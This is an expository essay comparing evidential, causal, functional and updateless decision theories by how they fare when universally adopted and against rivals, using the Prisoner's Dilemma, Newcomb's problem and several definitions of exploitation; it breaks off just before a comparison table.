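# Unexploitability as a test of decision theories among agents that use different ones

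## Decision theories and the games that divide them

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among an agent's options, given its beliefs and goals. Philosophers have mostly compared these theories by posing puzzles about a single agent and arguing over which choice is rational. Another method is to have agents with different theories play the same game and compare their payoffs. What matters then is how well a theory does when everyone uses it, and whether an agent with a different theory can profit at its user's expense. A theory is unexploitable, roughly, if it prevents others from profiting in this way, though a precise definition takes some care.

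Most decision theories share a core. They attach a number, the utility, to each possible outcome, and they rank acts by expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent acts that way:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Everyone in the debate accepts that the probabilities used to evaluate an act have to depend on the act, but they disagree about the kind of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the dependence is needed, with the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed when studying would raise it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the rival theories as different readings of the word "if", or in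 other words as different answers to the question "what would happen if I did this?"

### Four answers to one question

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected value given that she performs it. To calculate this value for an act a, she weights the value of each outcome o by the conditional probability P(o | a). The expected value therefore reflects everything the act would be evidence for, whether or not the act causes it.

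Causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The probability of an outcome o under an act a is usually written P(o | do(a)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To compute it, the agent sets her act to a in her model of the world, recomputes whatever is causally downstream of the act, and leaves everything else as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how this differs from conditioning on the act with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she took the $1, she probably had a good reason (perhaps a man nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills). But if she took the $1 instead of the $100 and her situation were otherwise the same, she would be poorer.

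The standard case in which EDT looks bad is the smoking lesion, a hypothetical in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. The CDT agent smokes. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has reflected on her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence smoking could give her, and so may smoke. That repaired version of EDT also gives the same answer as CDT in most of the cases below, so "EDT" here means the unrepaired version.

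In functional decision theory (FDT), a decision procedure can exist in more than one place, and an agent chooses as if setting its output wherever it is run or predicted. FDT uses CDT's formula but intervenes on the output of the decision procedure instead of on the act, giving P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where P stands for the agent's beliefs, G for her map of what depends on what, and x for what she has observed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) summarizes this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion neither runs nor predicts the agent's decision procedure, so the FDT agent smokes.

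FDT requires the agent to imagine a fixed function returning an output that it does not return. This is logically impossible, and no accepted theory covers reasoning from such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares take the map G as given and say that working it out from experience is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, reports a harsher objection, that probability functions require certainty about logical facts, so the probabilities FDT needs may not exist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a proposal from machine learning, tries to avoid the difficulty. Its agents condition on their own acts, as in EDT, but believe that their own policy is linked to the behaviour of agents who function similarly. The examples below are simple enough that the FDT answer is clear despite these problems.

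Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), changes what the agent chooses. The object of choice is a policy, meaning a full plan that fixes what to do for each thing the agent might observe, and a UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before any observations were made. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure out. For every policy f, compute

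EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E ranges over the ways events could run and M(f, E) is the probability of each under f. Take the policy with the highest score, and only then look at the observation and do whatever that policy assigns to it.

Dai's example is called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, with a predictor that never errs, the policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent who has seen heads and follows CDT or EDT from there keeps her money, while a UDT agent pays. Dai's first version of UDT picked outputs one at a time, so it could fail to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia page on the Alignment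 Forum, describes an agent who must give the same answer as her simulated self on the other side of a coin toss, and who might settle for $10 each when $20 each was available. Ranking whole policies instead of single outputs removes this problem.

FDT and UDT are closely related. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version of FDT, like UDT, chooses among policies. The two theories differ mainly in how they determine what depends on the agent's choice, with UDT nearer to EDT's conditioning and FDT nearer to CDT's interventions. They agree in the games below.

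### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name and its story. A prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each a better deal for confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent. Keeping silent is "cooperating" and confessing is "defecting". With the payoffs used throughout, Row's first, the game looks like this:

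| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 2 by defecting and 0 (the sucker's payoff) by cooperating. Defection is better for Row either way, so it dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, since from any other cell somebody gains by switching to defection. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no one can be made better off without making someone worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players prefer 3 to 2. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0, so a Pareto optimal outcome can still leave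 one player with the lowest payoff. The players also cannot both average more than 3 by randomising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the condition for this, which is that the reward for mutual cooperation must be at least the average of the payoffs to a lone defector and a lone cooperator. That average is 2.5 here.

The last idea is the security level, the most a player can guarantee whatever the others do. Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in a passage of their textbook *Essentials of Game Theory* that appears in Perlego's *Maximin Strategy*, describe a player who must commit to a strategy first, after which everyone else sees it and plays to hurt that player. Cooperation then guarantees 0, defection guarantees 2, and any random mixture of the two guarantees something in between, so the security level is 2. Maximising your guarantee is better advice in games of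 pure conflict than in games like this one, where an opponent may be quite happy to see you do well, but the security level is a useful baseline for measuring losses in both.

### A copy and a stranger

Now suppose Row's opponent is an exact copy of Row, with the same decision procedure and information, in a separate room. Both players know this.

The CDT agent notes that her choice has no effect on her copy's. Let q be the probability that the copy cooperates, whatever it may be. Then

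- cooperating is worth 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q
- defecting is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) = 3q + 2

Defecting yields 2 more than cooperating for every value of q, so she defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 2.

The EDT agent assigns different probabilities to the copy's choice depending on her own. Given that she cooperates, the copy certainly cooperates, so cooperating is worth 3. Given that she defects, the copy certainly defects, so defecting is worth 2. She therefore cooperates. If the copy is imperfect and matches her choice with probability r, whichever she chooses, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 5(1 − r) + 2r = 5 − 3r. Cooperation then wins only if r is above 5/6.

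Against the exact copy, the FDT agent calculates the same payoffs as the EDT agent, but for a different reason. Both players compute the same function, so if it returns "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 3, and if it returns "defect", both defect and she gets 2. UDT gives the same payoffs, because the copy adopts whatever policy she adopts.

Defenders of CDT are not persuaded by the higher score. They point out that the cooperating player would have had 5 instead of 3 if she alone had defected, and that she had no influence over what happened in the other room. Her cooperation is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "auspicious but not efficacious". Critics reply that an exact copy always defects when she does, so nobody in her position ever gets the 5. Whether reliably ending up richer makes an agent more rational is a separate dispute, and the argument here requires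 only that the payoffs differ.

The disagreement disappears when Row plays a stranger whose choice is independent of hers instead of a copy. An EDT agent's own cooperation is no evidence about what the stranger will do, so she uses the same q in both lines and arrives at the CDT calculation. The stranger is not running the FDT agent's procedure, so changing that procedure's output does not change the stranger's choice, and no policy available to the UDT agent changes it either. All of them defect, by the same margin of 2. In general, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, the theories agree whenever the act itself causes every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. Niceness plays no part in an FDT agent's decision to cooperate, which depends on who the other player is.

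Most real opponents fall somewhere between a copy and an independent stranger. For EDT the matter comes down to an estimate of r. FDT needs an account of when two different procedures are similar enough to count as one, and Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody has a full one. (The hope that similar reasoners in the same position will choose alike, whatever theory they hold, goes by the name of superrationality.)

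### Newcomb's problem

Another party's behaviour can match an agent's choice without being caused by it if that party is a copy of the agent or acts on a prediction of the choice. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969, involves a prediction. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise.

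EDT and FDT agents value taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so they take one. The CDT agent reasons that the $1,000,000 is either already there or not, and that both boxes hold $1,000 more than one in either case, so she takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two puzzles have the same structure. With the payoffs used here the match is exact, because each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces an opaque box that holds 3 if the other cooperates and a transparent box that always holds 2. Only the stakes differ. EDT recommends cooperation only if the copy matches the agent more than five times in six, but with a million dollars against a thousand, it recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

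Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, builds on that low threshold. Modest accuracy requires only statistical patterns in how people choose, and Neal argues that in such realistic versions of the problem taking both boxes is clearly right, as is defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Near-perfect accuracy, Neal thinks, would require simulating the agent's thoughts. An agent who cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation then has a causal reason to take one box, because the simulated choice determines whether that box is filled. So even CDT's answer depends on how the predictor works, as does FDT's. If the predictor goes only by eye colour, the FDT agent takes both boxes because the prediction does not depend on her procedure.

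Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, compares the average earnings of a population when CDT is imposed on all its members and when EDT is. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. The CDT population earns more on average if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001, and less if Δ is larger. The model's agents act independently and never meet, so it leaves out interaction between agents, which matters a good deal for games.

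Dai encountered this problem in the comments on the post that introduced UDT. Suppose two people each design an AI, and the AIs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's source code. If the designers would themselves defect in such a game, Dai reasoned, they should build their AIs to defect, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise elegant algorithm. Choosing a decision theory is then itself a move in a game, and the other designer may choose differently. Agents that cooperate with anyone they take for a copy get 3 each when they play one another, but a rival that passes for a copy and defects gets 5 and leaves them with 0, which is below their security level of 2. CDT agents get only 2 each when they play one another, but no opponent in this game can push them lower. The question is whether any theory can get 3 with its own kind and still guarantee at least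 2 against everyone else.

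## Two tests: how a theory does if all adopt it, and if rivals do not

Dai's two designers were playing a meta-game, in which each move is a choice of decision theory. *Delegative Decision Theory*, a series of online essays on what kinds of software people should let make their decisions, turns such a game into a benchmark.

Each chooser writes a theory on a slip of paper and puts it in a hat. A game is picked at random from a fixed pool. For each role in the game, someone draws a slip, notes the theory and puts the slip back. The theories then play the game, and the choosers learn how well they did. Because the slips go back in the hat, one chooser's theory can fill both roles in a two-player game, and the number of choosers need not match the number of roles.

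If there is only one chooser, every player in every game uses the same theory, and the meta-game measures the results this yields, called universalised performance. If there are two or more choosers, a theory may meet a different one, which someone may have picked specifically to profit from playing against it. By this benchmark, a good theory does well in both settings.

The benchmark contains no formula, but it is easy to supply one for two-player games. Let V(A, B) be the average payoff to a player who uses theory A against a player who uses theory B, where the average runs over the games in the pool and over both roles. Universalised performance is then V(A, A). If a share x of the slips say A and the rest say B, a player using A expects

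x V(A, A) + (1 − x) V(A, B)

and a player using B expects x V(B, A) + (1 − x) V(B, B).

All of these numbers depend on the pool. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the money evidential decision theorists win in Newcomb problems does not vindicate their theory, because the success does not generalise. Results from the next example, a pool that holds only the Prisoner's Dilemma, may not generalise either.

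### Three rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Three simple rules can stand in for full theories. Unconditional cooperators always cooperate, and defectors always defect. Ideal conditional cooperators never mistake the rule their opponent follows. They cooperate with one another and with anybody else who will cooperate with them, and they defect against everyone else. (Programs that read each other's code can carry out something close to this.) With the standard payoffs, the player on the left earns:

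| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a defector | Against a conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Defector** | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Now let a share x of the players follow one of the cooperative rules while the rest defect.

| | Followers of the rule earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperation** | 3x | 2 + 3x |
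| **Conditional cooperation** | 2 + x | 2 |

Unconditional cooperators earn 2 less than defectors, whatever their share x of the population. When each group is half the population, the cooperators earn 1.5 and the defectors 3.5. The cooperators must make up more than two thirds of the population to earn more than the 2 that each could have guaranteed by defecting. Conditional cooperators always earn at least 2, and when their share is x, they earn x more than the defectors.

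The payoff from switching to defection also depends on the number of choosers. If n choosers have all written "cooperate unconditionally" and one of them switches to defection, her slip is one in n, so her theory would earn 2/n + 5(1 − 1/n), or 5 − 3/n. With one chooser that is 2, less than the 3 she already gets, because there is nobody to exploit. With two choosers it is 3.5, and with ten it is 4.7. If everyone had instead written "cooperate conditionally", switching would earn her 2 regardless of the number of choosers.

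Universalised performance and unexploitability are therefore independent. Unconditional cooperation does well on the first and badly on the second, and defection does the reverse. A rule that defects against its own kind and cooperates with all others would do badly on both, getting 2 if everyone adopts it and 0 against a defector. Conditional cooperators do well on both, so the two tests do not conflict, at least in this game and with perfect recognition. A theory that does well on both may still not be the best reply to every rival. Against an unconditional cooperator, a conditional cooperator gets only 3, while a defector gets 5.

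### Whether choosers choose alike

Superrationality offers a reason to take the benchmark of universal adoption seriously even when there are many choosers. Hofstadter (1985) illustrates the idea with arithmetic in *Metamagical Themas*. Two schoolchildren in distant counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone also settles what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma, then everyone who reasons correctly will make the same move. A player who sees this knows that either all will cooperate or all will defect, and she prefers that all cooperate. Hofstadter requires each player to be rational, to count on the others to be rational, to count on them to count on everyone else to be rational, and so on.

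According to the argument, a chooser in the meta-game should pick a theory she would like everyone to adopt, because others in the same position will probably pick the same one. The benchmark equates this with Kant's categorical imperative, read as an instruction to choose as if everyone were going to choose the same way. Much of morality then follows from self-interest. For example, people should not lie or steal, because others facing the same decision will probably choose similarly, and each of them is better off if all refrain.

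The comparison with Kant only partly holds. Kant meant the imperative to bind people whatever they want and whatever others do. Superrationality appeals to what the chooser wants, and it gives her a reason to cooperate only if her choice correlates with other people's, which the benchmark acknowledges is an empirical matter. But the two ideas share a difficulty. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, compares working out which decisions correlate with one's own to working out the maxim behind an act, as Kant's imperative requires. Nobody seems to know how to find that maxim precisely, though some answers are clearly wrong. A player named Dennis cannot settle on "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" and expect the others to cooperate, because the same reasoning would lead a player named Dana to exempt Dana.

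The argument from superrationality needs a strong correlation between choosers only when defectors can exploit the cooperative theory. Suppose two choosers each pick a theory for a single game against each other, and let r be the chance that the other has picked the same theory. If the options are unconditional cooperation and defection, cooperation does better only if r exceeds 5/6, the same threshold as for the imperfect copy. When the cooperative option is conditional, it is worth 2 + r and defection is worth 2, so any positive r is enough.

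The requirement also loosens as the number of players grows. In Oesterheld's version of a game by Hofstadter, each of twenty people either gives $2 to every other player or takes $5 for herself. Giving is the better choice if it is evidence of more than 2.5 additional givers among the other nineteen, so her giving has to raise each one's chance of giving by about 13 percentage points.

Hofstadter tested his argument in 1983. He sent twenty friends the same letter, asking each for a single choice that would count against all nineteen others. The payoffs were the standard ones in dollars, except that mutual defection paid $1. Universal cooperation would have given everyone $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15, less than the $19 that defecting would have guaranteed them. Some of the cooperators had not used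 Hofstadter's argument either. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer to the argument than most. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, predicted six or seven cooperators, and calculated that defecting would bring him about three times as much as cooperating. He had used his own inclinations as evidence about the others, but he treated his final decision as independent of theirs.

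Hofstadter's sample of twenty friends was small, and he later wished that his letter had stressed how rational all the players were. Other evidence is mixed. Oesterheld cites experiments, beginning with Shafir and Tversky's in 1992, in which participants defected less often when they did not know the other player's choice. 97% defected when told that the other player had defected, 84% when told that the other had cooperated, and only 63% when told neither. Superrational reasoning would produce this pattern, because a person's choice is evidence about the other player's choice only while the latter is unknown. The usual explanation is that the participants were irrational. Oesterheld leans towards the view that people have no strong superrational intuitions in everyday life, and thinks that the conditions for superrationality are usually not met on Earth.

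The premise is also limited because someone who cooperates for superrational reasons learns something about others who accept those reasons, but nothing about people who reject them. Oesterheld's example is a game against nineteen people known for making fun of superrationality. In the meta-game, the choice of someone who deliberately picks a different theory correlates least with anyone else's, so an argument from correlation cannot replace a test against rivals.

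### Older versions of the two tests

Moral philosophers asked what happens when everyone follows a theory, and when only some people do, well before anyone turned these questions into a benchmark. Derek Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if people who all follow it successfully are certain to do worse, by the theory's own standard, than if none of them had. Self-interest is self-defeating in this sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players who both follow it get 2 each when they could have had 3 each.

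Parfit thought this defect was more serious for some theories than for others. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, attributes to him the view that no plausible moral theory may ever be self-defeating in this way, and replies that morality sometimes is. According to the profile *Derek Parfit*, he thought the defect was not fatal to the theory that it is rational to pursue one's own interests. A defender of CDT can likewise say that it is not fatal to CDT, because CDT tells an individual what to do and was never meant as a code for groups. This is a fair reply for someone choosing only for herself, but someone choosing for many agents at once, like the lone chooser in the meta-game, bears all the losses that the defect causes.

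*Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* describes a difficulty for rule consequentialists, who judge an act by whether it conforms to the best set of rules. They must decide how many people to imagine following the rules. If everyone accepts a moral code, rules for deterring offenders are a burden with no benefit, so the best code leaves them out. Brad Hooker therefore evaluates codes at 90% acceptance, a figure that Michael Ridge, also a rule consequentialist, describes as pulled out of thin air. Ridge averages over every level of acceptance instead. The same difficulty arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At x = 1 both cooperative rules earn 3, so universalised performance does not distinguish them, and if checking on opponents lowered the payoff even slightly, unconditional cooperation would do better.

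Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, had already asked for success at every level of adoption at once. He was writing about utilitarian theories, whose followers all want the best overall consequences, and he distinguished three properties that such a theory might have:

- PropAU: any individual who satisfies the theory produces the best consequences she can, given her circumstances, which include what everyone else is doing.
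- PropCOP: if everybody satisfies the theory, they produce the best consequences that any pattern of behaviour could.
- Adaptability: whoever satisfies the theory, and however many they are, they jointly produce the best consequences they can, given the behaviour of everyone else.

Adaptability implies the other two and is stronger than both together. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* points out that collective theories fail adaptability when only one agent follows them, since playing your part in the best plan for everyone may achieve nothing if nobody else plays theirs.

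Regan's main example has two agents, Whiff and Poof, each with a button. They care only about the value of the outcome, and neither can influence the other.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Act utilitarianism tells each agent to do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances. Both agents obey it if both push, but they also obey it if neither pushes, because either one would have lowered the value from 6 to 0 by pushing alone. The theory therefore has PropAU and lacks PropCOP.

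Regan proves that no theory of the form "An agent should do that act which . . ." can be adaptable. Suppose some theory of this form is adaptable and always gives each agent at least one act that satisfies it. In the button example, if Poof does not push, Whiff can satisfy the theory only by not pushing, since otherwise changing Whiff's act alone would improve what the theory's followers achieve. Likewise, if Whiff does not push, Poof can satisfy the theory only by not pushing. So when neither pushes, both satisfy the theory but get 6, when together they could have had 10. This contradicts the assumption that the theory is adaptable.

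Regan's own theory avoids the problem by requiring a procedure as well as an act. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. Two agents who leave their buttons alone because neither looked for a partner have not followed the theory. Regan's approach resembles conditional cooperation, which also depends on who the other player is.

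An adaptable theory can still be exploitable. Suppose a follower of Regan's theory meets a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the good is the sum of the two payoffs. Cooperating produces 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting produces 2 + 2 = 4, so she cooperates and gets the sucker's payoff of 0. This is no objection to Regan, who wanted followers to do as much good as possible no matter who lost out, but agents with goals of their own do care who loses out.

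The difference also shows up in the mixed populations above. If a share x cooperate unconditionally and the rest defect, the population's average payoff is 2 + x. If the same share cooperate conditionally, the average is 2 + x², because refusing to be exploited lowers the defectors' payoffs by more than it raises the conditional cooperators'. Averaging over every level of adoption, as Ridge proposes, favours unconditional cooperation if everyone's payoffs count (2.5 against about 2.33) and conditional cooperation if only the payoffs of the theory's followers count (2.5 against 1.5).

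### Games that universal adoption does not settle

The button game also raises a problem for V(A, A). Two CDT agents who each expect the other to push will push and get 10. If each expects the other not to push, neither will push, and they get 6. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each pushes with probability 3/8 and the expected value is 3.75. Everyone's using CDT does not determine which equilibrium occurs, so V(CDT, CDT) has no single value until something else fixes the players' expectations. Regan calls such theories indeterminate and thinks the problem is common in real life, in cases like voting, paying taxes and saving resources in a shortage.

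Superrational players do better here, since if both are going to do the same thing, they will obviously push. This depends on their confidence in one another, which can be fragile. In a game that Hofstadter credits to the mathematician Bob Wolf, twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above one in ten, so if they decide independently, each of them must be about 89% reliable. Hofstadter describes how a slight doubt can grow, because a player who notices herself wavering has reason to think everyone else is wavering too.

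In some symmetric games, it is also a mistake for both players to do the same thing. In Regan's example, the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Identical reasoners who must act alike get at most 3. If each independently pushes with a probability of 0.8, they average 3.2, which is the best they can do without some way of telling themselves apart. With any way to have one push while the other holds back, even an arbitrary convention, they get 4.

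Asymmetric games make matters worse, because "the same choice" may not mean anything when the roles differ. Suppose two players must agree on one of two plans. The first gives Row 4 and Column 1, the second gives Row 1 and Column 4, and both players get nothing if they disagree. One theory might always insist on Row's favourite plan and another on Column's. Each theory's users average 2.5 with their own kind, since they are in each role half the time, so the two theories' universalised performance is equal. But when a user of one theory meets a user of the other, both get 0, whichever role each is in. Neither profits from the other's loss, so this is hardly exploitation, but it shows that two theories with the same good score under universal adoption may do badly when their users meet. The random assignment of roles makes the choosers' situation symmetric even when the game is not. A chooser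 who knew that her agent would always be Row would have every reason to back the theory that favours Row.

### Choosing a theory by means of a theory

A chooser already needs a way of making decisions to decide what to write on her slip. Suppose that the only theories available are unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. A chooser who reasons by CDT takes the other slips as given. Whatever the others write, defection earns her 2 − 3/n more, which is positive when there are at least two choosers, so she writes "defect". A superrational chooser expects the others to write what she writes, so she writes "cooperate". They disagree for the same reason that CDT and its rivals disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and adding another game to settle how to fill in the slips would only repeat the disagreement.

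Adding conditional cooperation narrows the gap. If every other slip reads either "defect" or "cooperate conditionally", even the CDT chooser does better by writing the latter, because her slip may fill both roles, in which case writing it causes both players to cooperate. If everyone else defects, she earns 2 + 1/n by cooperating conditionally, instead of 2 by defecting. But if some of the others cooperate unconditionally, defecting earns her more once twice their number exceeds the number of conditional cooperators, including her.

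Oesterheld describes a CDT agent in a similar position. She learns that a perfect predictor will copy her tonight and have her play against the copies tomorrow. If she can commit today, she will commit to cooperating, because this will cause the copies to cooperate too. CDT thus recommends that she stop following CDT in this game. It does not recommend this when the copies already exist, because nothing she does now affects them.

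Some philosophers would deny that any of these payoffs bear on which choice is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, taking both is rational, even though almost everyone who takes only one leaves with a million dollars. If that is right, the meta-game measures how well agents do by using a theory, but not whether the theory is true. That is enough for someone choosing software to act on her behalf, since she can install a theory for its results without believing it.

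## What it means to be exploited

Suppose an agent and a rival play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The rival will accept only one bargain, in which the agent cooperates in all four rounds and the rival defects in one. That would give the agent 9 and the rival 14. If the agent refuses, the rival will defect throughout and both will get 8. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, considers it obvious that the agent should refuse.

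Yet accepting would leave her 1 better off than refusing, 3 worse off than under full cooperation, and 5 behind the rival. Exploiting an agent means, roughly, profiting by making her worse off, so whether the rival exploits her depends on which of these comparisons we use. People who study programs, repeated games, betting and poker use different ones.

### The sucker's payoff and the security level

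The narrowest definition concerns a single Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code. Write X(Y) for the move that program X makes against program Y, with C for cooperation and D for defection. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call X unexploitable if there is no program Y such that

X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D

An unexploitable program never gets the sucker's payoff, whichever program it plays. Whether a program meets this standard can depend on which opponents are considered. JustBot, one of the paper's examples, cooperates with any program that it can prove would cooperate with another program, FairBot. No program in the family that the paper mainly studies can exploit JustBot, but a program outside the family can, by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against everyone else.

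This definition does not account for what a player gets in return for a bad round. If it has to hold in each of the four rounds above, it rules out the bargain that gives the agent 9 and her rival 14, because she cooperates alone once. It would also rule out a deal in which the rival defects alone once and the agent then defects alone three times, even though she would get 15 and the rival 5.

Another definition uses the security level, which is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee. An agent is unexploitable in this sense if her expected payoff never falls below that level. This definition applies to any game and depends only on total payoffs. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the security level is 2 and only the sucker's payoff is below it, so this definition rules out the same outcomes as the previous one. Over four rounds the security level is 8, so the agent who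 accepts 9 is above it.

Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, values this guarantee because it does not depend on the other players being rational. It holds even if they are malicious, mistaken or broken. But it protects nothing above the agent's security level. If the players can randomise, a rival could hold her to exactly that level, 8, and take 14⅔, which is more than the whole gain from cooperating, without breaking the guarantee.

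### Never falling behind

Some work on repeated games compares the agent with her rival instead. A strategy is unbeatable, according to Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, if it always obtains at least as much as the opponent's. Ueda (2022), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, treats "cannot be beaten" and "cannot be exploited" as the same thing and extends the definition to many players. Player j's strategy is unbeatable if

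S_j ≥ S_k for every other player k

whatever strategies the others use, where S is a player's average payoff per round over infinitely many rounds.

This comparison makes sense if relative success decides which strategies survive. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that a player in an evolutionary contest would turn down a change that raised her own payoff if it raised her opponent's more. In classical game theory she would accept it, because her opponent's payoff matters to her only as a clue to what the opponent will do. She would not refuse 9 just because someone else gets 14.

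Comparing an agent's payoff with its rival's also requires a common scale. Doubling every number in the rival's utility function doesn't change what the rival wants or does, but it turns a tie at 12 each into 12 for the agent and 24 for the rival. The work on unbeatable strategies mostly avoids this problem by keeping to symmetric games, in which the players have interchangeable roles and payoffs.

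Averaging over infinitely many rounds hides some losses as well. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is unbeatable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by Ueda's definition. But over four rounds against an opponent that always defects, it gets 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and the opponent gets 11. The gap stays at 5 however many rounds they play, so the average gap per round approaches zero.

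Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, allow for such gaps. They call a strategy essentially unbeatable if no opponent can build a total lead larger than the largest lead possible in one round. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma that limit is 5, so a rival who scores 14 against 9 does not exceed it. They study a player who copies the opponent's last move whenever the opponent did better with it. They prove that this imitator is essentially unbeatable in every symmetric game with two moves, even if the opponent is infinitely patient and knows in advance what the imitator will do. In rock-paper-scissors, however, such an opponent wins every round, and the imitator becomes a "money pump".

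An imitator can avoid being beaten and still do very badly. Duersch and colleagues discuss the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. Both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose an imitator starts by swerving against an opponent who always drives straight. The imitator falls behind by 3, then copies the opponent and drives straight from then on. The opponent's lead never grows, but both get 0 in every later round, when swerving would have guaranteed the imitator 1. By contrast, a driver who always swerves never drops below her security level of 1, but an opponent can beat her 4 to 1 in every round.

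### Falling short of a fair bargain

Yudkowsky's own definition came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. It takes for granted some outcome N that the agent regards as fair, her fair point, and it has two parts:

- The agent should do worse than N only if the rival also does worse than N.
- If bargaining fails, she should do worse than the Nash equilibrium only if the rival also does worse than the Nash equilibrium.

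With (12, 12) as the fair point, a bargain that gives the agent 9 and her rival 14 is exploitation, since she gets less than 12 and the rival gets more. Yudkowsky argues that she should refuse it because rivals who can read her code will never offer her 12 if they see that she would accept 9. Once a rival has decided to offer only 9, accepting gains her 1, but a policy of accepting loses her 3 against every rival who would otherwise have agreed to the fair bargain.

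By contrast, the rule allows a bargain that gives the agent 10 and the rival 11, because both get less than the 12 they would each get from the fair bargain. Accepting it therefore gives no rival a reason to hold out for it. These are expected payoffs, and the players can reach them only by randomising. They get equal payoffs in any round where they make the same move, so an average gap of 1 requires the agent to cooperate alone in 0.2 rounds on average. The other rounds could, for example, average 2.4 of mutual cooperation and 1.4 of mutual defection.

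The table applies these definitions to four possible outcomes and lists the agent's payoff first. "Never behind" here means that the agent's total is at least the rival's, so even a small shortfall counts as being behind.

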